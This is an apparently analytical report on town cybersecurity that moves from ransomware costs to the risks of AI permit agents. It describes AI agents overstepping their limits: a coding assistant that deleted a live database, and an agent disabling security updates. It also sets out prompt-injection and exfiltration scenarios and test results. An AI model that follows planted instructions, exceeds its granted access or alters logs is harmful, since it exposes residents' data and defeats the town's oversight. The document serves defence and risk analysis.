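ITIF writes that the campaign "affected" more than 1,100 servers belonging to state and local governments, including schools and public universities. According to TechCentral.ie, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns American public bodies about cyber threats, had detected more than 1,100 *vulnerable* servers, not 1,100 break-ins. Attackers were actively targeting more than 150 state and local agencies, which MS-ISAC notified. At about the same time, Cybersecurity Dive reported at least 300 confirmed compromises among SharePoint customers worldwide. Attackers probably broke into well under 1,100 local governments.

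A patch came too late to secure the servers that attackers had already entered. Google's security researchers saw intruders steal cryptographic keys and install web shells, small programs that let them return later. A county that patched its server afterwards would have kept new attackers out, but the earlier ones could still have got back in. Finding intruders takes a different skill from installing updates, and few small counties employ anyone who has it.

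The flaw affected only SharePoint servers that organisations ran themselves, not SharePoint Online, which Microsoft hosts. For a small town, this is a strong argument for hosted software, which the vendor patches. But the town then depends on the vendor's security, and Help Net Security reports that outside companies were involved in nearly half of the breaches in Verizon's data.

### Too few people, and less help

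The Nationwide Cybersecurity Review is the best national source on local defences. It rates the maturity of public bodies' security programmes from 1 to 7, with 5 as the recommended score. The 2024 review covered 4,151 bodies, 3,538 of them local (Center for Internet Security, *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review*, 2025). StateScoop reports that only 35% of local governments met the maturity benchmark in what appears to be the 2023 edition, compared with 46% of state governments. Four-fifths of the participants had fewer than five dedicated security employees.

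These results probably overstate how well local governments are defended. The review is voluntary, and most of the country's tens of thousands of local governments did not take part. Cities Today's *Funding remains biggest challenge for cybersecurity leaders* reports that bodies that had taken part for at least two years scored 23% higher than newcomers. The review may have helped them improve, or better-run bodies may be more likely to return. In either case, a town that has never taken part is likely to be less well defended than the average participant.

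Public institutions struggle to hire security staff even when they have the money. ITIF estimates that roughly 500,000 to 700,000 security jobs are unfilled nationally, and private companies pay more. Many towns have therefore relied on outside help, and some of that help has become less certain.

MS-ISAC membership was free until 23 June 2025, two weeks before the SharePoint attacks started. ITIF reports that MS-ISAC offered half-price membership to some bodies and free access to some small ones, but expects that many small governments may be unable to afford even the reduced fees. MS-ISAC still had more than 18,000 member organisations that August, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Strengthening Critical Infrastructure* (2025). The fees had been in place for only seven weeks, which was probably too short to show their full effect.

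Towns can't use the main federal grant programme to pay these fees, because the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 rules for the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program exclude MS-ISAC membership. Congress extended the programme's authority through September 2026 but added no money, which ended new grant opportunities, according to ITIF. The proposed PILLAR Act would extend it to 2033 with additional funding.

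Grants may not reach the smallest jurisdictions, because applying for them and reporting on them takes so much staff time that, according to ITIF, some leave available funds unused. ITIF also reports that in Pennsylvania, each of the 67 counties had built its own security services before the state introduced shared ones. A town with two IT staff might gain more from a county team that finds and patches its servers than from a grant its staff don't have time to apply for.

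## What does a ransomware attack cost a town?

About half of the ransomware victims in Sophos's 2026 survey spent less than $375,000 on recovery, not counting any ransom. Estimates reach $17 million for the attack on Atlanta and $18.2 million for the attack on Baltimore. The ransom is often a small part of the total. The largest totals include money the city had already spent, money it expected to spend later, and revenue it expected to collect late.

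The cost to a town can include a ransom, investigators' fees, new equipment, rebuilt software, lost revenue, overtime and legal claims. When services stop, residents also suffer losses, which published totals almost never include.

Columbus, Ohio, refused a $1.9 million ransom demand in 2024 and spent $7.3 million on recovery, according to Comparitech's *Ransomware attacks on US government organizations have cost over $1.09 billion*. Forensic work, repairs and data analysis cost $2.4 million, lawyers $1.95 million and identity theft protection $1.6 million. The last two items make up almost half of the bill. Better backups would probably have done little to reduce them, because they arise mostly from stolen data and backups only help with locked files.

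Suffolk County, New York, spent $17.4 million after an attack in 2022, including $5.4 million on the initial investigation and $12 million on new hardware. Some of the hardware spending may not be a true cost of the attack, because a county that replaces ten-year-old servers is buying early what it would have needed anyway. Few published bills separate repairs from improvements.

The cost of overtime is harder to find in a town's accounts. Salaried IT staff who work every night for a month may add nothing to the payroll, even though their other work goes undone.

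### Atlanta, 2018, and Baltimore, 2019

Reports put the cost of the ransomware attack on Atlanta at either $2.6 million or $17 million. The lower figure is the value of the emergency contracts the city signed in the first weeks after the attack, for investigators, technical help and crisis communications. The higher figure comes from a confidential city estimate that the Atlanta Journal-Constitution and a local television station obtained in August 2018. The estimate listed about $6 million in contracts for security services and software upgrades, plus about $11 million in possible further costs, including new computers and phones.

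The $17 million was therefore partly a forecast, although both Comparitech and ITIF describe it as money Atlanta spent. The $2.6 million is too low because it leaves out everything the city bought after those first weeks. Both figures are far higher than the ransom the attackers demanded, which was about $55,000.

Baltimore's $18.2 million also mixes two kinds of cost. The city's budget office expected the IT department to spend $10 million on recovery by the end of 2019, including $4.6 million already spent by late May. The other $8.2 million was revenue the city expected to lose or receive late, such as property taxes, fees and fines. Carlton Fields' *Baltimore's Three-Week Ransomware Is a Warning for Other Local Governments*, a law firm's note from the time of the outage, says that such totals can include revenue lost when payment systems are down. ITIF gives a range of $10 million to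 $18 million, which probably reflects the same split.

Late revenue costs a city much less than lost revenue. If the whole $8.2 million had arrived three months late, and the city could have earned 4% a year on it, the delay would have cost about $82,000. Some of the money may never have arrived, so the attack cost between about $10 million and $18.2 million. Comparitech counts the full $18.2 million as recovery spending.

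### Hamilton, 2024

Hamilton, Ontario, has nearly 600,000 residents. On 25 February 2024, attackers disabled about 80% of the city's network and demanded roughly C$18.5 million, according to Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025). The city refused to pay. The attackers tried and failed to destroy all of its backups, but Hamilton still could not recover some systems, including those for permit applications, fire department records and traffic signals.

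The City of Hamilton's costs had reached C$5.7 million by 28 May 2024, three months after the attack, according to its *Cybersecurity Update*. When it published that update on 19 June, the city had restored 45% of its 228 applications. A second *Cybersecurity Update* put the costs at C$7.4 million by 24 July. CP24's *Costs to deal with City of Hamilton ransomware attack climb* (2025) reports that they rose to C$9.6 million in October and to C$18.3 million by 30 June 2025, more than three times the May 2024 figure.

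Hamilton spent more than C$14 million of its C$18.3 million cyberattack repair bill on outside experts. Infrastructure, staffing and other costs came to more than C$1 million each, according to CP24's *Hamilton taxpayers on the hook for full $18.3M cyberattack repair bill* (2025). Hamilton had to hire most of the expertise even though it has about 8,000 full-time employees, and a town with two IT staff would have to hire nearly all of it.

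The final cost would be higher than C$18.3 million. The local television station CHCH reports that the city was to pay the consulting firm Deloitte C$388,000 a month until November 2026, which would add about C$6.6 million from July 2025. This excludes a rebuilding programme of roughly C$30 million, much of which would presumably have been necessary at some point without an attack.

Hamilton had cyber insurance, but its insurer denied the claim. The policy excluded losses whose root cause was missing multi-factor authentication (MFA), and the city had not finished introducing it. A staff member told councillors that the insurer had asked for MFA in late 2022. The Hamilton Independent's *Hamilton cyberattack insurance claim denied due to policy exclusion* reports that an outside legal review agreed with the denial and that the city did not take the matter further.

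The insurer's refusal left taxpayers with the full bill. The claim was for only about C$5 million, CHCH reports, so taxpayers would have paid more than C$13 million even if the insurer had accepted it.

### Suisun City, 2026

Early on 7 August 2026, malicious software infected the network of Suisun City, California, which has just under 30,000 people. It affected 911 call routing, police and fire dispatch, and access to records. The city shut down its whole network to contain the damage and preserve evidence, declared a state of emergency and closed City Hall, according to SC Media's *Suisun City, Calif. grapples with cyber incident* (2026). Police and firefighters kept answering emergency calls through Solano County's dispatch centre.

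Signs pointed to ransomware, but five days later the city had not confirmed it or given a cost. Any figure it gives will probably cover contractors and equipment, but is unlikely to include the time residents lost because City Hall was closed, or any extra minutes an ambulance took because a dispatcher in another building had to look up an unfamiliar street. SC Media reports no ambulance delays, and the county's help may have prevented them, but a more isolated town might have no neighbour able to take its calls.

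Even ordinary delays can be expensive for residents and builders. Suppose a three-week closure holds up 60 building permits, and each delay costs the applicant $1,000 in idle workers and loan interest. The applicants lose $60,000 in total, but the town's accounts show only some late permit fees.

### Who pays the ransom?

In Sophos's 2026 survey, 72% of the local and state bodies whose files attackers had encrypted paid to get their data back, the highest share of any sector, compared with 48% overall. The survey splits 1,214 victims of encryption among more than a dozen sectors, so the government group is probably about 80 organisations, and the 72% could easily be off by ten points either way. Chance could therefore explain government's lead over the next sector, media and entertainment (64%), but probably not its lead over the average.

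Public disclosures suggest a much lower payment rate. Comparitech found 36 American government bodies that confirmed paying between 2018 and 2024 and just over 220 that confirmed they did not, so about 14% of those that disclosed their decision had paid. Part of the gap is due to embarrassment, since, as Comparitech notes, a body that refused to pay has more reason to announce it. Sophos's survey was also anonymous, covered 17 countries and asked about attacks in a single year. The true American rate probably lies between the two figures, but neither source gives enough information to narrow the range.

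Small organisations face smaller demands. In Sophos's survey, victims with revenue under $50 million, which would include many small towns, faced a median demand of $140,000 and paid a median of $50,000. These medians come from different sets of victims, so the gap between them doesn't measure a negotiated discount. Victims who disclosed both numbers typically paid 95% of the demand. Some small places have paid far more than $50,000. Riviera Beach, Florida, approved a payment of nearly $600,000 in 2019, and Lake City, Florida, paid about $500,000, according to ITIF.

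Paying a ransom removes only part of the cost of an attack, so the gap between Atlanta's $55,000 demand and its $17 million estimate does not show that the city should have paid. A town that pays must still find out how the attackers got in, remove them, check every machine and deal with any stolen data. Hamilton's finance chief told councillors that the city would have had costs whether or not it paid, and the city's advisers warned that criminals' decryption tools are often unreliable.

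Paying the ransom sometimes works. Wood County, Ohio, paid $1.5 million in December 2024 and had its systems back soon afterwards. A public body with no usable backup may have little choice but to pay, particularly if the locked system dispatches ambulances.

North Carolina and Florida passed laws in 2021 that forbid public bodies from paying ransoms. Florida had eight attacks in 2019, three in 2021 and 2022 combined, and eight again in 2024. Comparitech concludes that the bans have not deterred attackers, who may not check which state a victim is in. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect, and a ban might still save money by stopping payments.

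### Reading the averages

*The State of Ransomware in State and Local Government 2024*, a Sophos report (Mahendru, 2024), found that the mean cost of recovery for state and local governments more than doubled, from $1.21 million in 2023 to $2.83 million in 2024. The group of victims also changed, so these figures don't show that the same kind of attack became twice as expensive. In the 2023 survey, attackers had hit 69% of respondents and encrypted files in 76% of attacks. A year later they had hit only 34%, but encrypted files in 98% of attacks. The 2024 average therefore included fewer attacks without encryption to pull it down.

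A fairer comparison spreads the cost over all the governments in each survey, including those that suffered no attack:

*2023: 0.69 × $1.21 million = $0.83 million*

*2024: 0.34 × $2.83 million = $0.96 million*

On this measure the cost rose by about 15%, and even that may be noise. The 2024 mean is based on about 92 victims among the 270 governments surveyed, so eight bills of $20 million each would explain the whole increase.

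Large bills also explain why the mean cost in Sophos's 2026 survey of all sectors, $1.70 million, was so far above the median of $375,000. About 71% of victims spent less than $1 million, and 10% spent more than $5 million. If each bill fell in the middle of its reported cost bracket, the mean would be $1.67 million, close to Sophos's figure, and the top tenth of victims would account for half of the total cost.

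The median better reflects what a typical victim paid, but an insurer that covers hundreds of victims needs the mean because it also has to pay the few very large bills.

### How Comparitech reached $1.09 billion

Comparitech estimates that 525 ransomware attacks on American government bodies from 2018 to 2024 cost $1.09 billion in downtime. ITIF repeats the figure without explaining it. The method has three steps:

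1. Comparitech found 67 bodies that had published both a recovery bill and the length of their outage, and divided each bill by the number of days. Columbus's $7.3 million over 71 days comes to $102,817 a day.
2. It averaged these daily costs across all years, which gave $131,074.
3. It applied this rate to the other attacks. If it did not know how long an outage had lasted, it used the average for that year.

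The "downtime" figure is therefore mostly an estimate of recovery spending, such as lawyers and new servers. It leaves out most of what residents lost while services were down.

The second step probably inflates the total. Suppose a city spends $1 million on a five-day outage and a village spends $100,000 on a 50-day outage. Their daily costs are $200,000 and $2,000, which average $101,000. Multiplying that average by all 55 days gives $5.6 million, although the two places spent only $1.1 million. The estimate is too high because short, expensive outages raise the average daily cost, which is then applied mostly to days from long, cheap outages.

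Comparitech's cost estimates depend heavily on the daily rate used for downtime. Government bodies attacked in 2024 reported an average cost of $23,796 a day. At that rate, the estimated 2,603 days of downtime in 2024 would have cost about $62 million, but Comparitech's total for the year is $262 million. Its *On average, government offices suffer a month of downtime after ransomware attacks* uses nearly $83,600 a day for its worldwide estimate. A 2022 edition, *Ransomware attacks on US government organizations cost over $70bn*, put the American total at $70.4 billion for 5,642 days, or about $12.5 million a day. The newer edition's total is 98% lower, even though it covers two more years of attacks.

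The public bodies that publish their costs are also likely to be larger, so the rate may be far too high for a village. On the other hand, the count leaves out undisclosed attacks. The $1.09 billion figure may be the right order of magnitude, but it shouldn't influence a decision about a single town.

### What should a small town expect to lose?

A town's expected annual loss from ransomware is its yearly chance of an attack multiplied by the average cost of an attack. No source gives a sound figure for that chance, so this estimate assumes 5%. At Sophos's mean cost of $1.70 million, the expected loss is 0.05 × $1.70 million = $85,000 a year, and each additional percentage point of risk adds $17,000.

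The $1.70 million may be too high for the example town of 20,000 people. Sophos surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, most of them outside government, and asked them to include lost business opportunities, which matter less to a town than to a shop. A town with a few dozen servers is also unlikely to face a bill of $10 million. If its costs could never exceed $1 million, the brackets in Sophos's survey would give an average of about $540,000. As a rough check, Hamilton's bill had reached just over C$30 per resident by mid-2025, and at that rate a town of 20,000 would pay about C$610,000, or some US$450,000.

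| Assumed average cost | 2% yearly chance | 5% yearly chance | 10% yearly chance | Each added point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 million | $34,000 | $85,000 | $170,000 | $17,000 |
| $540,000 | $10,800 | $27,000 | $54,000 | $5,400 |

The lower row may be too low. Investigators' fees do not fall in proportion to a town's size, and small organisations stop fewer attacks before encryption begins. American victims also face higher costs than average, with a mean across all sectors of $1.91 million in Sophos' *State of Ransomware in US 2025* (2025), against $1.53 million for all countries that year. The mean cost for government in 2024 was $2.83 million, slightly above the all-sector mean of $2.73 million. Both rows exclude the ransom and residents' losses.

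The choice of row can change whether a protection is worth buying. One that costs $10,000 a year and lowers the risk by one point is worth buying at $17,000 a point but not at $5,400. Similarly, if the permit agent raised the town's yearly chance of an attack from 5% to 7%, it would have to save at least $34,000 a year to offset the added risk on the higher estimate, or $10,800 on the lower one.

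The $85,000 a year is an average. A town with a steady 5% chance of an attack each year has a 40% chance of at least one in ten years. An insurer can spread the losses over many customers, but a town whose claim is refused has to pay the whole cost out of one or two budgets.

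## What does an AI agent add to the attack surface?

Few American towns seem to run AI agents yet. Most AI tools in town halls are chat assistants, which write text for a person to use. An agent adds one weakness that ordinary office software doesn't have, prompt injection. It also brings new versions of familiar weaknesses, such as logins with too much access and unpatched software.

### How common are agents?

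Eight states reported having some agentic tools in production, according to *Beyond Generation* (2026), a report by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. In summer 2025 NASCIO also asked 51 state and territorial technology chiefs whether employees in their own organisations used generative AI in their daily work. *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025) reports that 82% said yes, up from 53% a year earlier. This figure is less useful for agents because the question covered generative AI in general. A chief with only a few employees using generative AI could also answer yes, so *Beyond Generation* is wrong to report the result as 82% of employees.

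The other 82% figure comes from Salesforce's *The Rise of the Agentic Government*, and is the share of organisations that had adopted agents. The research firm IDC surveyed 118 federal, state and local leaders for the report. Salesforce sells agents, including the one in Kyle, Texas. Almost all the respondents help to lead AI adoption at their agencies, so they are probably keener on AI than most officials. The published results don't separate towns from federal departments.

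Surveys of small governments show more modest use. A university centre in Wisconsin sent 579 surveys to cities and villages and received 92 replies. According to WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026), 65% of respondents used AI occasionally or frequently. Among users, 58% kept to general tools for staff, such as help with drafting emails, and 13% had public-facing tools such as chatbots. Only 2%, or one or two of about 80 users, applied AI to large and complex problems. The survey did not count agents separately, and some of the chatbots may be able to take actions as well as answer questions.

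*AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) found a similar pattern among 35 respondents, mostly from Pennsylvania townships and boroughs of 5,000 to 20,000 people. They used AI mainly for writing, summarising and meeting notes. Most had no AI policy, and more than a quarter used free personal accounts for work. *AI at the Local Level* (Grace, 2026) reports that 44% of 54 municipal officials in a Tyler Technologies survey were experimenting with generative AI such as chatbots. All three samples are small, and officials who are interested in AI are more likely to reply.

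The agents that states are trying or considering mostly handle paperwork. NASCIO's examples include a pilot at the Texas Department of Transportation, where an agent would help assign complaints and balance staff workloads. In July 2025 Virginia's governor ordered a pilot of an agent that scans regulations for conflicts with state law. Alaska is considering an agent that would complete government transactions for residents, including filling in forms and checking eligibility. The Virginia agent reads the state's own documents, so an outsider has little chance to influence it. The Alaska agent would handle material from the public and act on personal records, much like the permit agent in the example town.

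A town can also acquire an agent without deciding to. NASCIO expects many chat tools to gain abilities gradually, and says the shift to an agent comes when they begin taking small actions such as filing a help-desk ticket or routing a document for approval. If those abilities arrive in a routine update, the town may never review them.

Some chat assistants already pose some of the same risks as agents because they can read a user's mail and files. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. A specially written email could expose private data without the user clicking on anything. More than half of the Pennsylvania respondents said their workplaces had introduced tools like Copilot. To assess its exposure, a town should therefore ask what each AI tool can read and do, whatever the vendor calls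 it.

### How a document becomes an instruction

A clerk who opens a permit application knows which words came from the town's manual and which came from a stranger, but a model receives both in one sequence of text. For the permit agent, the sequence begins with the vendor's instructions and the town's checklist. The agent software then adds the new email, the text of its attachments and whatever the records database returns. After each addition, the model uses the whole sequence to produce the next step, and the software carries it out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as common to the agents studied.

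The vendor can label the email as outside material. But the labels are text too, and nothing ensures that the model will follow them. If an attachment contains a sentence that reads like an order from the town's IT department, the model may treat it as one.

Conventional computers have a similar problem, because they keep programs and data in the same memory. Attackers used to place code where a program expected data and get the computer to run it. Modern machines can mark an area of memory so that nothing stored there will run. Pirch and colleagues point out that language models have no equivalent barrier. Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, so that these attacks succeed less often. Training alone does not protect well enough, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, which summarises a report by the Center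 for Internet Security.

An attacker can hide the planted text in a web page's markup or metadata, where the clerk would never look. It can also last beyond one message. If the permit agent saves a summary of a poisoned application in the permit file, the instruction may reach the model again when the agent next opens that file. Help Net Security describes a demonstration called Morris II, in which a malicious email entered the database of an AI email assistant. The assistant then wrote emails that contained the same instruction along with private information.

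A town hall is especially open to prompt injection. A company can often restrict an agent to messages from known customers, but a building department has to accept applications from any property owner, contractor or architect, usually with attachments and from addresses it has never seen. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) says the technique is likely a growing threat to state and local governments, partly because attackers are already testing it.

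People also follow planted instructions, which is why phishing works, but a clerk who receives an odd request can ask a colleague, and another clerk might ignore it. Towns that buy the same product run the same model with similar instructions, so an email that tricks one town's agent will probably trick others. An attacker may also be able to buy access to the model and practise on it without alerting anyone.

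### Whose permissions does the agent use?

When the permit agent sends the records database a request to change a file, the database checks whether the agent's login allows the change. It cannot check whether the request began with the clerk or with a stranger's attachment, which is known as the confused deputy problem. If the town gave the agent an administrator login, someone with no account could reach tax and police records by sending an email.

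The person misusing the agent may also work for the town. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can write to almost any file. An employee outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. A town whose agent did this would lose records it needed to investigate a break-in.

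*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a version of this problem that requires no deception. Employees ask a shared agent for documents they could not open themselves, and the agent fetches them with its own, broader credentials. In the example town, a summer intern with no access to police files might get one by asking the agent.

One remedy is to give the agent only the access rights of the person making the request, so that the intern's request would fail. This works for an agent that takes requests from staff, but it helps less with the permit inbox, because an applicant has no rights in the town's systems. There, the agent needs someone else's rights to do its job, and the town must decide the minimum it needs.

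### Stolen keys

The permit agent's software stores one key or token for the mailbox and another for the database. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that such keys are easier to steal when they never change, several agents share them, or the organisation stores them carelessly. A thief can then issue commands under the agent's name.

Attackers misused a service account in this way in Dallas, and an agent may make such misuse harder to spot. A script that copies the same folder every night would stand out if it suddenly searched the tax records, but the permit agent opens different files each day, in an order that depends on the mail.

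Agents can also reach credentials that nobody meant to give them. Programs often keep credentials in the settings of the machine they run on, where other programs may be able to read them. Goel calls the permissions an agent inherits from its surroundings "ambient authority". Suppose the two IT staff install the permit agent on the server that also runs the nightly backups. The agent may then be able to read the backup key, which it doesn't need for checking permits. A planted instruction could lead it to send that key to an attacker, who could delete the backups the town would need after a ransomware attack.

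### Add-ons and control panels

Connectors link agents to other software, and owners can give their agents new abilities with downloadable add-ons, often called skills. Most of these come from third parties. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers, offer more than a million skills. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. Some attackers give their tools names similar to those of legitimate tools. A clerk looking for a better way to read building plans could install the wrong add-on, which might then run with the agent's permissions.

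Agent software also has flaws. OpenClaw accumulated more than 100 published vulnerabilities between its release in November 2025 and May 2026, including five critical and 41 high-severity ones. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) cites a study that found 19 flaws that could let an attacker run code, spread across 11 agent frameworks. Each flaw adds to a queue that the two IT staff already struggle to clear. A town that buys a hosted agent leaves the patching to its vendor. But if an employee installs OpenClaw on a town laptop, the IT staff may not know that they need to patch it.

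Many agents have a control panel, a web page for setting their instructions, permissions and connections. If the town leaves the panel open to the internet behind a weak password, an attacker can rewrite the agent's instructions directly. Pirch and colleagues left control panels out of their tests because existing research already covers how to secure a website. That is fair, but a known fix helps only if someone applies it, and Hackney did not apply the simple fix for its abandoned account.

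### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent with too much access can do harm even when nobody is attacking. SC Media's *How the ‘Lethal Trifecta’ sets the conditions for stealing data on command* mentions a coding assistant from Replit that ignored its instructions and deleted a live database. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how an agent with the goal of keeping a system running might turn off security updates because they require restarts.

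Goel measured a mild form of this. In 40% of test runs, an agent used a tool that can execute almost any command, although its task required only reading and writing files. A mistake with such a tool can affect the whole machine, unlike a mistake with a file-reading tool, though the choice might do no damage on most days.

For a town, wrongful disclosure may be a more common problem than deletion, since Verizon's data show that public bodies already often send information to the wrong person. A permit agent could make the same mistake by attaching the wrong file to a reply, and a fault in its setup could repeat the mistake for every application that week. But a well-tested agent might misaddress fewer letters than an overworked clerk, which would lower the town's risk.

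### Three conditions for theft

In 2025 the blogger Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out.

If the permit agent sends its own replies, it meets all three conditions, because it can look up property records, read mail from strangers, and write back to them. An attacker could email an application with a hidden instruction to look up a particular homeowner and include the details in the reply. The agent would then send the attacker the homeowner's phone number and floor plan. The attacker would need no password or malicious software, and the logs would show an ordinary reply to an application.

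The town can block this theft by removing any one of the conditions, but other harms remain:

| Condition removed | How the town could do it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Give the agent a copy of the records with only public details | An attacker gets a permit marked as approved, or has the agent mislead applicants |
| Untrusted content | Let the agent read only details that staff have checked and entered | The agent makes a mistake, or a thief uses its keys |
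| A way to send data out | Save replies for the clerk to send, and block the agent's access to the web | An attacker has the agent change or delete permit files |

The removal has to be complete. SC Media's columnist, an engineer at Oso, which sells access-control software, warns that ways for data to leave are easy to miss. A draft reply might contain an image stored on the attacker's server. When the clerk opens the draft, the mail program fetches the image, and the web address it requests can carry private data from the record. The town would therefore have to strip images from drafts as well as hold the drafts back. An online form with a free-text box has a similar gap, because an attacker can write instructions in the box.

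The columnist regards access to private data as a given, since most agents are useless without it. In a permit office, untrusted content is nearly as hard to avoid, so the easiest condition to remove is probably the agent's ability to send information out on its own. But having a clerk check each reply uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and a clerk who has approved 300 good drafts may not read the next one closely. The town could instead write a set of standard letters and let the agent choose among them. The agent could send these without review, because a fixed letter can't include a homeowner's phone number.

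Willison's test covers only data theft. A ransomware gang that wants to lock files needs an agent that can change them, even if the agent can't send anything out. An agent with an administrator login but no outgoing mail would pass the test and could still destroy the town's backups.

### Why 99% is not enough

A model that resisted 99% of planted instructions would do well in many fields. SC Media's column cites Willison's view that in security, 99% is a failing grade. The reason is that attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

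*1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63*

or 63%. The same calculation gives the chance of at least one success for other rates:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Making the model ten times more resistant helps, but an attacker can cancel the gain by sending ten times as many emails, which costs very little. The attacker could also spread the 100 attempts across 100 towns that use the same agent, sending one email to each, and would have the same 63% chance of getting into at least one of them.

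Real attempts aren't independent. A model that resists a message once will probably resist an identical copy, so 100 copies count as far fewer than 100 independent attempts. An attacker who changes the wording each time gets closer to the odds in the table, and one who learns from each failure may beat them. If the town noticed the first ten hostile messages and stopped the agent, the risk in the first row would fall from 63% to 10%. But somebody would have to review the messages the agent rejected, and a town with nobody to read its logs is unlikely to do that.

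### What tests found in 2026

Goel's experiment used a simple agent running on GPT-5.1, a model OpenAI has since superseded. Its five tools let it read files, write files, run commands, contact websites and start automated jobs. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without safeguards and counted the runs in which the agent went beyond its task.

The agent followed instructions planted in files in 90% of runs. In the two scenarios where it ran untrusted commands or scripts, secrets on the machine were exposed every time. In the fourth scenario, it used the powerful tool unnecessarily in 40% of runs. These rates are rough, since nine out of ten is consistent with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. Goel also designed the scenarios to bring out weaknesses and gave the agent no protection at first. Simple safeguards, such as removing secrets from the machine's settings, substantially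 reduced the unsafe behaviour. The experiment shows what can happen when someone installs an agent without precautions, but not how often a commercial permit agent would fail.

Pirch and colleagues tested four existing OpenClaw-type agents, mostly with the recommended default settings. They tried 16 attacks, such as reading another user's data, stealing credentials and altering logs. They made up to three attempts at each attack and counted it as successful if any attempt worked.

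| Agent | Design | Attacks that applied | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | General-purpose | 16 | 16 |
| IronClaw | Built for security | 12 | 7 |
| Nanobot | Small, simple code | 15 | 7 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted environment | 16 | 11 |

All four agents had at least one serious weakness. In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker only needed to be able to exchange messages with the agent, as any permit applicant could. The other five began with a malicious add-on. All seven successful attacks on IronClaw, the agent built for security, required only the ability to exchange messages with it.

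Two attacks worked on all four agents. One read another user's data, and the other made the agent send messages to people it had no reason to contact. In a permit office, the first could show one applicant another's correspondence, and the second provides the outbound channel that data theft requires. Log tampering worked on three of the four agents, so an attacker might have edited the records that a town checks after an attack.

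NemoClaw is the same agent as OpenClaw with restrictions around it, so comparing the two shows what the restrictions prevent. They stopped attackers from stealing credentials, changing the agent's settings and program files, and fetching arbitrary web pages, but they did not stop one user from reading or altering another's data. A restricted environment protects the computer from the agent, but the applicants' files are inside that environment with the agent, so the town needs a separate barrier between applicants.

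These results probably overstate the danger of a product that a software vendor hosts for towns. Pirch and colleagues chose agents that users install and extend themselves because they considered this kind the most exposed. A vendor can limit which tools the agent uses, keep customers' sessions apart and refuse add-ons. Still, the default settings are a fair guide to what two busy IT staff would use if they installed such an agent themselves.

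Most of the attacks on IronClaw still succeeded when Pirch and colleagues repeated them with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5 instead of the open Qwen model used in the main tests, though some needed rewording. GPT-5.5 resisted the attempt to read another user's data within the test's budget, so a better model helped in at least one case. Newer models released since then may resist more.

### Protecting the model and limiting the agent

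Some defences are meant to stop the model from following planted instructions. Suppliers train models to resist them, and vendors filter incoming text for suspicious wording or write firmer instructions for the model. These measures reduce the share of hostile messages that the model follows, which is one term in the earlier formula for yearly loss. They take the town little effort and leave the agent as useful as before. But an attacker can rephrase a message to get past a filter, and a strict filter may reject a genuine application.

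Other defences limit the damage when malicious instructions get through. Narrow permissions keep the agent out of police records. A restricted environment keeps it away from the backup key, and a list of allowed addresses stops it from contacting an attacker's server. Keys that expire within an hour are of little use to a thief who tries them the next day, and requiring a clerk's approval can prevent a harmful action. These measures also limit ordinary mistakes, and some of them limit what a thief can do with stolen keys.

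Pirch and colleagues go further and argue that designers should treat the model as completely untrusted, because making models resistant seems infeasible in the foreseeable future. That forecast may be too pessimistic, given how quickly models improve, but the advice doesn't depend on it. An attacker can make thousands of attempts against even a very resistant model, and the town can't measure how resistant its vendor's current model is.

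The outer limits also have drawbacks. The clerk's approval slows every reply, a restricted environment can block legitimate work, and an error in the permission rules can either stop the agent or leave an opening for attackers. Each town also has to have its own limits configured, whereas a supplier that improves its model protects every town that uses it at once.

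## How far does the ransomware record predict the risk from agents?

Nobody has enough data on breached AI agents to estimate a town's risk directly, and the ransomware record is the best substitute. It seems to be a good guide to which protections matter and which towns will lack them, but it is much less useful for predicting how often attacks on agents will succeed or what they will cost.

Using the record this way assumes that agents fail for the same reasons as mail servers and firewalls. The table compares six common causes of ransomware breaches with their nearest equivalents in a town that runs an agent.

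| Cause in the ransomware record | Counterpart in an agent deployment | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | A thief copies the key that the agent uses for the mailbox or database | Very close |
| Deceptive email | A message contains instructions that the model follows | Partial: the same inbox, but different defences |
| Unpatched systems | The agent's software or its connectors have known flaws | Close if the town runs the software, weak if a vendor does |
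| Over-powerful accounts | The agent has more tool access than its task needs | Very close |
| Poor monitoring | Nobody reviews what the agent read, changed or sent | Close, but misuse is harder to recognise |
| Untested backups | The town can't undo the agent's changes | Partial: backups help with deletion but not with leaks |

The ransomware record predicts the risk from agents most closely for keys and permissions. A valid login works on a database whether a thief took it from an agent or from an old script, and the remedies are the same. The town should change keys often, limit where each key works and give it few permissions.

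NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* supports this view. Over six months, a company team that tests agents by attacking them kept finding the same four faults in those it could exploit: too many people could use the agent, its tools could run arbitrary commands, nothing restricted its outgoing connections, and it could read passwords and keys in plain text. None of these faults is unique to AI. But NVIDIA gives no counts, and most of the agents it tested were ones users reached through chat, so we can't tell from the findings how common the faults are in town halls.

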